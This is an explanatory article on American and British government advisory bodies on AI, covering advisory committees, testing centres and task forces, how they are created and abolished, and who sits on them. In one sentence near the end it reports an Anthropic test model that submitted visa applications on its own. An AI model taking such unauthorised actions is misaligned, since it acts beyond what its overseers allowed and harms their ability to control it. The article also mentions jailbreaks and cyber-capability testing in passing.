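# Government advisory bodies and AI safety policy

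## What government advisory bodies on AI are and what they can do

A government advisory body on artificial intelligence (AI) is a group that gives a government information or recommendations about the technology but cannot issue binding rules. Its members may be company executives and professors who meet a few times a year, salaried scientists who test AI models, or senior officials working to a deadline.

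By late 2026 the United States had all of these, though some were working better than others. The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, a November Associated Press story in La Nación. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's word for AI. Researchers normally keep it for systems far more capable than people. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, was preparing a report on the risks of AI. Its 120 days began on 15 October, when it adopted its charter. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that its first meeting ended with a request for a risk study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a committee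 mostly of people from outside government.

### Why governments seek advice on AI

The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, know far more about those models than any official does. They hold the training records and internal test results, and they mostly decide what to share. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to share safety data on advanced systems with the federal government, but President Trump repealed it within hours of taking office in January 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) depends on voluntary agreements with developers, which Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* lists among the centre's tasks after its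 2025 redesign. New York State launched its own testing programme in November 2026, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the researchers can study only what companies disclose publicly, which excludes unreleased models.

The Super Intelligence Force plans to work out how AI laboratories should warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards), according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. This was still only a plan in October 2026, which suggests that officials had mostly learned of such events when a company chose to tell them.

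Outsiders who do get access find vulnerabilities, though. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models before launch. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the institute found. There are also questions that nobody, including the companies, can answer well yet, so advisers have to do more than relay what developers already know. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), gives the example in La Nación of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only whether the booking exists will pass an agent that made a serious mistake along the way. Kapoor knows of no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

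The other reason is the speed of change. In December 2026 UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved "Zero Energy", the hardest cyberattack test it had designed, which simulates the computer network of a fictional research company. The test took five months to design, build and secure. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help. The two times are hard to compare, because building a network and breaking into it are different jobs, and this network had no human defenders. A bigger problem for policy is that the models solved the test the first time the institute used it. A test that a model passes outright shows only the minimum the model can do, and the institute itself called the result a floor.

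Legislation moves more slowly than advice. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) notes that Congress has passed no law broadly regulating AI. New York has one, the RAISE Act, which the governor signed in 2025 and which requires large developers to register by 1 January 2027. UK AISI dates the "striking" progress in cyber capabilities to the months since April 2026, after the act was signed but before its duties begin. A statute has to fix its definitions and thresholds in advance. A large part of the appeal of advice is that an adviser can revise it the next month, although nobody has to follow it.

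### Three types of body

An *advisory committee* consists wholly or partly of people from outside government, who serve part-time for a term. In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) governs these committees' charters, balance of membership, openness and renewal. PCAST is the best-known example. It can have up to 24 members from industry, academia and government, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025), and each president forms it anew. OnMSFT reported that Trump's first choices included Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. A committee like this has no laboratory, so it relies on what its members already know, which in an executive's case may be a great deal about one company.

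The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) has a firmer legal basis than PCAST because an act of Congress requires it to exist and lists its subjects, including American competitiveness, the science of AI, the workforce and accountability. It still has to persuade the officials it advises. In a report for the incoming Trump administration, NAIAC (2025) pointed out that its subjects were consistent with four priorities of Trump's first term.

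A *technical centre* is a government unit with full-time specialist staff that tests AI models and reports what it finds. The two main examples here are UK AISI and CAISSI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2026 administration officials told CAISSI to stop issuing public reports, but it went on evaluating models internally, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. It could therefore still give its findings to officials, but outside researchers could no longer check them. New York's programme is a borderline case because the state launched it but the testers are scientists at a Binghamton University research centre.

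A *task force* is a temporary group, usually of serving officials, with a set assignment and often a deadline. Unlike a committee of outsiders, it has members who already run parts of the government. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force, which reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes another task force, at the Justice Department. It organises the department's AI-related cases, and prosecutors should notify it, when it asks, before they seek charges in such a case. This procedure binds people inside the department and creates no new duty for AI companies.

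| | Advisory committee | Technical centre | Task force |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | Outsiders, wholly or in part; part-time | Full-time specialist staff | Usually serving officials |
| **Tenure** | A term | Open-ended; staff can outlast a government | Temporary, often with a deadline |
| **Access to models** | Second-hand, apart from what members know from their own jobs | Direct, where developers agree to it | Second-hand, through companies and agencies |
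| **Output** | Reports and recommendations | Test results and guidance on measurement | A report or plan; coordination between agencies |
| **Legal force** | None | None | None over companies, though members keep the powers of their own offices |
| **AI example** | PCAST | CAISSI | Super Intelligence Force |

A body's name does not reliably show what type of body it is. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* required the Pentagon to set up a "committee" by 1 April 2026 whose members include the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chiefs of the armed services. It is made up of officials, like a task force, but is required by statute. The House of Representatives had an AI "task force" led by two of its own members, which produced 66 findings and 89 recommendations in December 2024, according to the House Science Committee (2026).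 Membership can also overlap. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, co-chairs PCAST, and Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists him as an external participant in Trump's task force. He therefore takes part in both the group that commissioned the risk study and the group that is to write it.

### How they differ from a regulator

A regulator can make rules that bind companies, punish those who break them, and usually demand information. In car safety, for example, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, shares the data with the public and then sets national standards, as La Nación describes. CAISI does something like the crash tests, but it cannot set such standards. Neither can UK AISI, which also lacks direct regulatory powers. Transformer observes that nobody in the federal government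 or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit advanced models for voluntary government review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) recounts that in the same month the administration imposed binding export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and that the Commerce Department rescinded the controls at the month's end. CAISSI, then still called CAISI, was part of the same department and seems to have tested Anthropic's technology days before the ban. According to Transformer, those tests had little effect on what happened, and the decision came out of a contest between people with influence over the president.

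Congress could give an agency standing powers of this kind. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft that June. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. No advisory body has comparable powers. The Super Intelligence Force's initial powers were unclear. Senator Mark Warner, who welcomed Clayton's appointment, said in MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* that the authority of the new role was still unknown, including whether it would extend to reviewing the most advanced models.

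Advisory bodies can have influence without legal force. UK AISI has no more power to compel a company than its American counterpart, yet it appears to have more influence across its own government, feeding its findings into regulation and working with the National Cyber Security Centre.

### Two disputes

People disagree about whether the state should employ permanent AI specialists who stay when the government changes. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hopes such institutions will have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. CAISSI's turnover this year supports her case, with one director gone within days and the next within months. So does its budget of $10 million, which La Nación puts at about an eighth of UK AISI's and Transformer at a little over a sixth. Sacks and other White House advisers have warned that overzealous testing,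 whoever runs it, could slow deployment and hinder innovation. People also disagree about how close AI safety officials should be to the president. Some think moving them closer would bring them prominence and perhaps money, while critics fear that the White House would then soften or bury their findings. Much depends on whether public staff can keep up with the companies they test, and on whether presidents listen to experts they did not choose.

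The other dispute is over whether public bodies or the industry should lead oversight. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page commitment to four layers of controls and audits, including an outside auditor and a review by each company's board. Trump spoke of "tremendous self-policing" in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Those who favour industry leadership can argue that the industry has the expertise, and Trump adds that more regulation would handicap the United States against China. Critics reply that a company can limit an outside evaluator's access or drop the evaluator altogether. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice objects that decisions of immense public consequence are going unexplained. Public and industry oversight can also be combined. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would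 make outside audits a legal duty, and American stockbrokers have a self-regulatory organisation, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which sets and enforces rules for its members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The two disputes are separate, since a government could let industry lead oversight and still pay for its own experts.

### Names and dates

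The National AI Initiative Act, which gave NAIAC its mandate, became law in January 2021. In 2023 Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI, and that November NIST set up a US AI Safety Institute. The Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board (AISSB) advised the Department of Homeland Security in 2024. In January 2025 Trump announced a new PCAST. That February Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, and in June the Commerce Department turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026 CAISI lost a new director within days of the appointment, and in June it lost its freedom to publish. On 29 September Trump and the six companies signed the Accord, and the same day he ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House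 Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). He announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. By 12 October CAISI had become CAISSI, and the White House was planning to take over management of three of the agency's senior officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The Justice Department made its task force public on 5 November. On 3 December members of the Super Intelligence Force met the Accord's signatories. The meeting produced two dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026): the companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

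## How advisory bodies are created and abolished

An American advisory body is created by an act of Congress, a presidential order or a decision by the head of a department. That origin determines who can abolish the body and how long it takes, but it protects its members much less than the body itself. On 20 January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) dismissed the members of all its advisory committees at once, including the committees that Congress had created.

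### Three legal routes

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023) classifies committees by whether they are required. A committee is "non-discretionary" if a statute or presidential directive mandates it. It is "discretionary" if a department sets it up on its own authority, or under a law that allows but does not require it.

| | Statute | Presidential order | Department head's decision |
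|---|---|---|---|
| **Who creates the body** | Congress | The president, often by directing a department head | The department head, who must justify the need |
| **Who can dismiss members** | Usually the president or department head who appoints them | The president or the appointing official | The department head |
| **Who pays** | Usually the host department, from money Congress votes | The host department | The host department |
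| **Who can end the body** | Congress | The president | The department head, or the president through a general order |
| **How fast** | As slowly as any bill passes, though the seats can empty in a day | One signature | 16 days from presidential order to closure, for eight DHS bodies in 2025 |

Congress has the most control over an advisory body when it writes the law that creates it. The Congressional Research Service's *Creating a Federal Advisory Committee in the Executive Branch* lists the mandate, membership requirements, powers, funding and end date as choices for the drafters. Congress gave the National Security Commission on AI, for instance, a fixed term, which ended in 2021. In the 2015 financial year, 20 new statutory committees began work, while provisions for another 11 stalled in Congress. A president cannot alone repeal a law that creates a committee, but Congress usually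 lets the president or a department head appoint the members, and whoever appoints members can usually dismiss them.

A president can create an advisory body just by signing an order, and a successor can abolish it the same way. A presidential body also depends on the department that hosts it. President Biden's 2021 order on cybersecurity told the secretary of homeland security to establish the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), which studied major hacks. The director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the department, appointed the members, and CISA managed and funded the board, according to MeriTalk. A later president could therefore revoke the order, or leave it in force while the department appointed no members.

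A department head who wants to create a discretionary committee, meaning one that no statute requires, must explain why it is essential to the agency's business and in the public interest. The department head must also explain why the agency itself, an existing committee or a public hearing could not do the job, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). Closing the committee later requires much less justification. In February 1993 President Clinton, a Democrat, told agencies to eliminate at least a third of their discretionary committees. By 2011 there were 469 discretionary committees, 41% fewer than in 1993, according to *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies administrative procedure. President Trump ordered similar cuts in 2025.

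### How the Federal Advisory Committee Act works

FACA covers committees that the president or an agency establishes or uses and that have at least one member from outside the federal workforce, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*. The act does not cover groups made up only of federal employees, as many task forces are.

A committee starts with a charter, which defines its mission, its specific duties and how it will operate. According to the Congressional Research Service, the charter goes to the head of the agency, the House and Senate committees with jurisdiction, the Library of Congress and a secretariat in the General Services Administration (GSA) that oversees advisory committees across the government. The committee cannot meet until the charter has been sent to all of them. Congress learns that the committee exists and what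 it is for, but has no vote on the charter.

The members' points of view must also be fairly balanced. The act has no formula for this, so a lot depends on the officials who run the committee. In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a former member of the DHS science and technology committee describes how officials there handled it. The department gave him a form with an optional question about his political affiliation, because officials wanted to be able to show the press and the public that neither party had stacked the committee. He left the answer blank. Another member wrote "liberal Democrat" and still got his seat. The members he remembers included a county sheriff, a retired air force general, a senior executive and several academics.

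Meetings are open to the public, with the same exceptions as federal commission meetings, such as when members discuss classified material or trade secrets.

Under the U.S. Code (2013), a committee established by the president or an agency head ends two years after it starts unless the president or that agency head renews it. A committee established by Congress also ends after two years unless a law gives it a different duration. Each renewal requires a new charter. Committees established by Congress that last longer than two years must file a new charter every two years, and under the current U.S. Code they cannot do anything except prepare the charter until they have filed it.

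FACA exempts the advisory committees of the Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Reserve, according to the *Federal Advisory Committee Act* chapter of a guide to administrative law. The act also exempts committees of the National Academy of Sciences, although agencies can use those committees' advice only under certain conditions.

Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act of 2002 lets the secretary of homeland security create advisory committees and exempt any of them from FACA, as long as the department publishes a notice of the committee's purpose and membership. An exempt committee can meet in private, and its membership need not be balanced. It still expires after two years unless the secretary extends it. There is a reasonable case for closed meetings, since few companies would describe a power grid's weak points in public. But closed meetings also prevent outsiders from seeing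 what the companies ask for.

### The AI Safety and Security Board

The AISSB was created and abolished in less than 18 months. Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 directed his homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, to set it up under section 871. Mayorkas named 22 members on 26 April 2024, including the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. The board was to recommend how essential services could adopt AI safely and to help the authorities deal with disruptions that AI might cause, according to TRT World. The department was worried about hostile states using AI for faster and larger attacks on pipelines, railways and other infrastructure. It planned the board's first meeting for early May.

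That November, DHS published the board's main public product, the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, which it had developed with the members. The framework proposes voluntary responsibilities for five groups: cloud computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society and public bodies. For example, it recommends that developers evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities and that operators monitor how AI systems perform once they are in service. The department had about two months left to persuade these groups to adopt it.

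On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which had given the AISSB its legal mandate. The same day, the acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, signed a memo immediately ending all memberships on the department's advisory committees. Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) names the AISSB among the boards that DHS emptied. The board continued to exist without members for almost seven weeks.

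Formal closure followed from Executive Order 14217, "Commencing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy", which Trump signed on 19 February. The order gave three senior White House aides 30 days to identify further unnecessary advisory committees and other government entities for him to terminate. Before the 30 days were up, the Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) ended eight bodies, including the AISSB, with effect from 7 March. The department gave one reason for all eight terminations, which was that they were in its "best interest". The notice was due to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, on 13 March, six days after the terminations took effect.

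Whether FACA applied to the AISSB is uncertain. Biden's order placed the board under section 871, which gave the secretary the power to exempt it. In the termination notice, DHS cited both FACA and the part of the US Code that contains section 871. This does not settle whether FACA applied to any single body on the list, because the same sentence covers the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which DHS had exempted from FACA when it founded the council in 2006. The answer affects how much of the board's work the public was entitled to see. It did not affect the board's termination, because once the order was revoked nothing required DHS to keep the board, and under either law the board would have needed renewal by about the spring of 2026.

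### Two other boards that lost their members

The CSRB lost its members on the same day, while it was reviewing the hacking of nine American telecommunications firms by Salt Typhoon, a group that US officials link to China. Its members were officials and private-sector experts who served as volunteers, and it had no power to regulate or punish anyone. The last of its three completed reviews, on the 2023 theft of government emails from Microsoft's systems, found that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, as SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* recounts.

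That review is good evidence that an advisory body without legal force can change a company's behaviour. In *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, Jeff Greene (2025) points out that Microsoft's chief executive responded with a company-wide directive to put security first. Greene led the White House team that drafted the board's founding order and later joined the board, so he has an interest in its reputation, but he criticises it in as much detail as he praises it. The order barely defined which incidents deserved a review. Members often had to step aside because of ties to the companies involved, and the board had no easy way to replace them with temporary voting members. It also could not compel anyone to cooperate. He thinks the biggest mistake was the board's closeness to CISA. During the Salt Typhoon response, companies feared that anything they told CISA about the break-in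 would reach the board, and he spent weeks assuring them that it would not.

Unlike the AISSB, the CSRB kept its legal basis. Trump left its founding order in force while repealing other orders on cybersecurity, and DHS did not include the board in the March terminations, so it could be revived at any time. At the end of May 2025, four senators complained that the board's Salt Typhoon review had in effect ended on 20 January (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025). By mid-September the administration had still appointed nobody to the board.

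Two bills from the autumn of 2026 would create successors by statute, and they differ on the points that Greene raises. Senator Edward Markey's bill would set up an independent board of five members with the power to subpoena evidence, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The board would have to publish its findings and would run an anonymous scheme for reporting near-misses. Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November. It sets criteria for choosing incidents and requires a majority vote before each investigation, which would answer Greene's complaint about vague standards. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, the bill's National Cyber and AI Investigations Board would sit inside CISA, which is the arrangement Greene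 regrets most.

A 2022 law on gun violence mandated the Federal School Safety Clearinghouse External Advisory Board, which brought together researchers, superintendents, civil rights groups and parents of children killed in school shootings. The board met once, in October 2024, and was still setting its priorities when the January memo arrived. In *Trump Admin. Axes Newly Created School Safety Board*, Blad (2025) reports asking DHS whether it would bring the board back and getting no direct answer. DHS did not name the board in the March notice either, so the legal requirement for the board remained after its membership ended.

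The same thing happened across the department. Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, attached a list of 35 DHS committees and their legal origins to a letter of protest. The list is imperfect, since it attributes the school safety board to the department's own authority while the letter describes the board as mandatory. By his count, Congress had created 20 of the committees, covering subjects from boating safety to aviation security. DHS dismissed the members of all 20 in its January memo, but none of the 20 was among the eight bodies it closed in March.

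### The case for and against the dismissals

In the memo, Huffman justified the dismissals by citing a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" and to putting national security first. Future committees would work only on the department's core mission, and former members were welcome to reapply. An unnamed spokesperson told Education Week that DHS would no longer tolerate committees that "push agendas" against its security mission, the president's agenda or Americans' constitutional rights.

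Troy Edgar, then Trump's nominee for deputy secretary, made a more specific case against the CSRB at his Senate hearing. He thought CISA had overstepped its authority and that the board had been "going in the wrong direction", beginning with its leadership. He said the department would reconstitute the board "at the right time", and that CISA would meanwhile handle the Salt Typhoon investigation. Greene, who served the opposing administration, also saw the board's tie to CISA as a problem, but he wanted the board to be more independent rather than to follow the department's priorities, as Edgar did.

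Another argument for dismissing all the members is that a new president has little reason to take advice from people his predecessor picked. Annie Fixler of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Cybersecurity Dive that such turnover is fairly standard when administrations change, though she regretted anything that slowed the telecoms review. But the former member of the science committee joined under George W. Bush and stayed into Barack Obama's second term, so at least one DHS committee had gone through a change of party without a mass dismissal.

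In his letter of 29 January, Peters accepted that every president has a right to his own advisers, but he called it "brash and shortsighted" to dismiss everyone without qualified replacements ready, because this interrupted security work and delayed activities that the law requires. He asked the new secretary, Kristi Noem, to reinstate the old members or appoint new ones quickly. His complaint was narrow enough that Noem could have met it in full by appointing Republicans.

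When the gap opened, Axios noted, Trump had yet to make key cybersecurity appointments, so new officials facing a major incident would have had fewer outside experts to call. Congress also lost a source of independent analysis, which Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* (2025) argues legislators need for oversight. As for the misuse of resources, the CSRB's members were unpaid, although Greene acknowledges that each review required a lot of staff.

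Representative Bennie Thompson accused Trump of trying to stack the CSRB with loyalists. By September 2025 there was no sign of that, because the board had no members. The fear was better founded at the health department, where Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises on vaccines and chose replacements who included several critics of vaccines, according to the Daily Herald. On the DHS boards, Peters had the stronger case. Nobody seriously disputed the administration's right to choose its advisers, but if it only wanted new ones, it is hard to explain why it appointed nobody to the CSRB in eight months.

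### The National AI Advisory Committee

NAIAC, the committee of outside experts that advises the president on AI, has about as much legal protection as an advisory committee can get. Under the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* section, the secretary of commerce "shall" establish it and appoint its members. The law exempts NAIAC from the section of FACA that contains the two-year expiry and the duty to file a new charter every two years, so it seems to be free of both. It cannot lapse by accident, but no official has to decide every two years whether it is still worth having.

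The committee's mandate covers 13 subjects, and safety is a fairly small part of it. The committee is to advise on whether the National AI Initiative, the government's programme for coordinating AI research, adequately addresses ethical, legal, safety and security issues. This task concerns the government's own programme more than the models that companies release. Two other subjects give the committee more scope to consider safety: the state of AI science, including progress towards artificial general intelligence, and the oversight of AI systems through regulation and other means.

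The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) used that latitude to address AI safety. When NIST (2023) announced the committee's first report in June 2023, the focus areas for its later work included "Safety and Assurance" for generative AI. In October 2023 the committee adopted a recommendation called "Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems" (NAIAC, 2025). The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute the following month, though the timing alone does not show that the recommendation led to it. By October 2024 the committee's page on the government's AI website, *National AI Advisory Committee*, also listed a set of findings and recommendations titled "AI Safety".

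NAIAC was still working when DHS removed the members of its own advisory committees. Eight days after the inauguration, NAIAC voted for a draft report to the new administration with ten priority areas for AI policy. According to Akin's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025), the report was meant to outline near-term steps and start a discussion with Trump's AI officials. The report's first cross-cutting priority was American competitiveness and innovation.

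This vote, on 28 January 2025, seems to be the committee's last public activity. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page, updated on 22 July 2026, shows no scheduled meetings. It invites nominations and says members may have to advise on Trump's AI Action Plan. It describes the membership only in general terms, and anyone who wants the members' names must email NIST, so it is not publicly known whether the committee had any members in 2026. FACA requires open meetings, so a working committee would normally leave some public record.

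The statute does little to prevent this. It doesn't set the number of members, a minimum number of meetings or a deadline for filling seats. Members can get their travel expenses, but the section gives the committee no budget of its own, and the committee depends on NIST for administration. Its only firm obligation is to report to the president and Congress, first by 1 January 2022 and then at least every three years. NAIAC missed the first date by more than a year. If the January 2025 report counts as a submission, the committee could legally wait until January 2028 to submit another. Congress may change these terms sooner. In January 2026 a House subcommittee held a hearing to prepare for renewing the act that created NAIAC, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026).

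### What a statute protects

When a statute requires an advisory body, the government must keep the body but can leave its seats empty. DHS closed bodies that no statute required and left the required ones vacant. The same happened at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research. It abolished 12 advisory committees that no statute required, including those for geosciences and for the mathematical and physical sciences, according to The California Tech's *All 22 National Science Board Members Removed* (2026). The National Science Board, which advises and oversees the foundation, lost all its members but survived as an institution because Congress had created it in 1950.

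Its members had no such protection. Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration* reports that on 24 April 2026 all 22 received an email on Trump's behalf that ended their positions immediately and gave no reason. They served six-year terms, staggered so that the board would never turn over all at once, but this works only if presidents let members finish their terms.

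Funding an advisory body is also a separate decision from establishing it in law. Congress stopped funding its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and the office closed although the law that created it remained in force. An advisory committee inside a department can be weakened by more routine decisions, because officials there decide how much staff time it gets.

A law also cannot make officials pay attention to a committee's advice. The former DHS committee member recalls that some of the undersecretaries for science he worked under valued his committee's advice and others did not. He did not attribute the difference to party politics.

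Congress can at least write duties that are easier to check. Its defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to have an AI Futures Steering Committee, which must meet every quarter and report by 31 January 2027. Legislators will know within weeks of that date whether the Pentagon has complied, but they may have no comparable date for NAIAC until 2028.

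## Who sits on advisory bodies, and whose interests they bring

The official who can dismiss an advisory body's members usually also appoints them. Most members of both the AISSB and the PCAST that Trump named in March 2026 came from business, but only the AISSB also included civil rights advocates and elected officials.

### Representatives and experts

An outsider on an American advisory committee normally has one of two legal roles. A *representative* speaks for a group with a stake in the subject, such as an industry or a trade union. The government expects a representative to be partial, so the federal conflict-of-interest laws do not apply. A *special government employee* is a temporary official who gives a personal expert judgement and is expected to work no more than 130 days in a year. These members must report their financial interests to the agency's ethics staff. Section 208 of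 the federal criminal code makes it a crime for them to take part in a "particular matter" that would affect those interests or their employer.

The phrase "particular matter" covers a contract, an application or a rule aimed at one industry, but not broad policy that affects many different groups. Members of FACA committees are also exempt when a matter affects their employer only as one company among many, although this exemption does not extend to shares they own in that employer. The appointing official can waive the ban for a committee member if the need for the member's services outweighs the conflict. An executive might therefore have to leave the room when a committee discusses buying his company's software, but could probably stay for a discussion of national AI strategy.

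The AISSB's members were all representatives. The Department of Homeland Security's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) ruled out special government employees and provided for up to 35 representatives, serving two-year terms at the secretary's pleasure. Representative status makes sense for Sam Altman, since nobody would expect the head of OpenAI to be neutral about the company. It is odder for Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, because computer scientists had not chosen her to speak for them. The company leaders on the board owed the department no disclosure or recusal under the rules for special government employees. According to the notice, the secretary had also exempted the board from FACA, citing the sensitivity of its subject.

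Agencies have misused the representative role before. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some agencies routinely appointed experts as representatives, and so did not check them for conflicts of interest.

The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) did not specify which role PCAST's members would have. The difference matters more for PCAST than it did for the AISSB, because several PCAST members own large stakes in companies that its advice could affect.

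### Two memberships by background

The table below counts the 22 members of the AISSB and the 13 initial members of PCAST. It leaves out the AISSB's chair, Alejandro Mayorkas, and PCAST's chairs, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios (the president's science adviser). Federal News Network published the list of AISSB members, and *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) describes the PCAST members' posts. "AI or chip company" here means a company that develops general-purpose AI models, rents out the computing power to run them or designs the chips.

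| Background | AISSB, April 2024 | PCAST, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **AI or chip company** | 8 (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon Web Services, IBM, Nvidia, AMD) | 6 (Meta, Alphabet's former president, two from Oracle, Nvidia, AMD) |
| **Other industry** | 5 (Adobe, Cisco, Delta, Northrop Grumman, Occidental Petroleum) | 6 (Dell, a venture capitalist, a nuclear and a fusion company, founders or former heads of a cryptocurrency exchange and a farm-data company) |
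| **Academia** | 1 (Stanford) | 1 (University of California, Santa Barbara) |
| **Civil society** | 5 (two civil rights groups, a digital rights group, an AI testing group, a think tank) | 0 |
| **Public office** | 3 (governor of Maryland, mayor of Seattle, White House science adviser) | 0 |
| **Total** | 22 | 13 |

Some of these placements are debatable. Adobe, Cisco and Dell sell products for AI or with AI in them, and counting them as AI companies would raise the first row to ten on the AISSB and seven on PCAST. The industry totals would stay at 13 of 22 and 12 of 13. SecurityWeek wrote of the AISSB that "corporate executives dominate", and they make up a much larger share of PCAST.

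Presidents have not always filled PCAST this way. Taylor writes that eight of the 15 people who served on it in Trump's first term were university scientists and seven came from industry. Only two of those seven were chief executives, and the rest were heads of research or chief technology officers. Taylor finds a similar mix under Clinton, Bush, Obama and Biden. The minutes of PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024) list 28 members, including the mathematician Terence Tao and Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally. Biden gave Nvidia's seat to Dally, while Trump gave it to the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. A chief scientist can probably explain better how a system fails, but a chief executive can decide what the company does about it.

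AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026) notes that Trump's order on PCAST requires members to have "diverse perspectives and expertise in science, technology, education, and innovation". But COSSA's *Trump Announces New Members to PCAST* reports that none of the 13 members has experience in social or behavioural science. The balance could still change, because the council can have 24 members and the White House said in March that it would appoint more soon.

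### What the members could know about model safety

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Alphabet could have told the AISSB things that no other member knew, such as how often their models failed internal safety tests. But each knew this mainly about his own company and would have had to disclose it in front of three competitors. Chief executives also depend on what their staff choose to tell them. The chipmakers know how much computing power their customers are buying, which helps predict how fast models will improve, but they do not normally see how a customer's model behaves in testing.

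Meta was the only company building frontier models whose current chief executive sat on the initial PCAST. Google's co-founder, Sergey Brin, was also a member, but OpenAI and Anthropic had no seat. Both of those companies had disclosed serious incidents with their models by the autumn of 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. PCAST, like any outsider, would have to ask the companies for the details.

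Delta and Occidental could describe what happens when software fails in an airline or an oil business, and what they would need to know from an AI supplier before relying on its product. They could not see how the supplier trained or tested the model. PCAST's nuclear and fusion executives know about supplying electricity to data centres, which has little to do with how models behave. The investors on PCAST know which companies are growing and what they plan to sell. The Associated Press wrote in La Nación that Sacks and another former White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, had expertise in technology investment rather than the technical evaluation of AI models.

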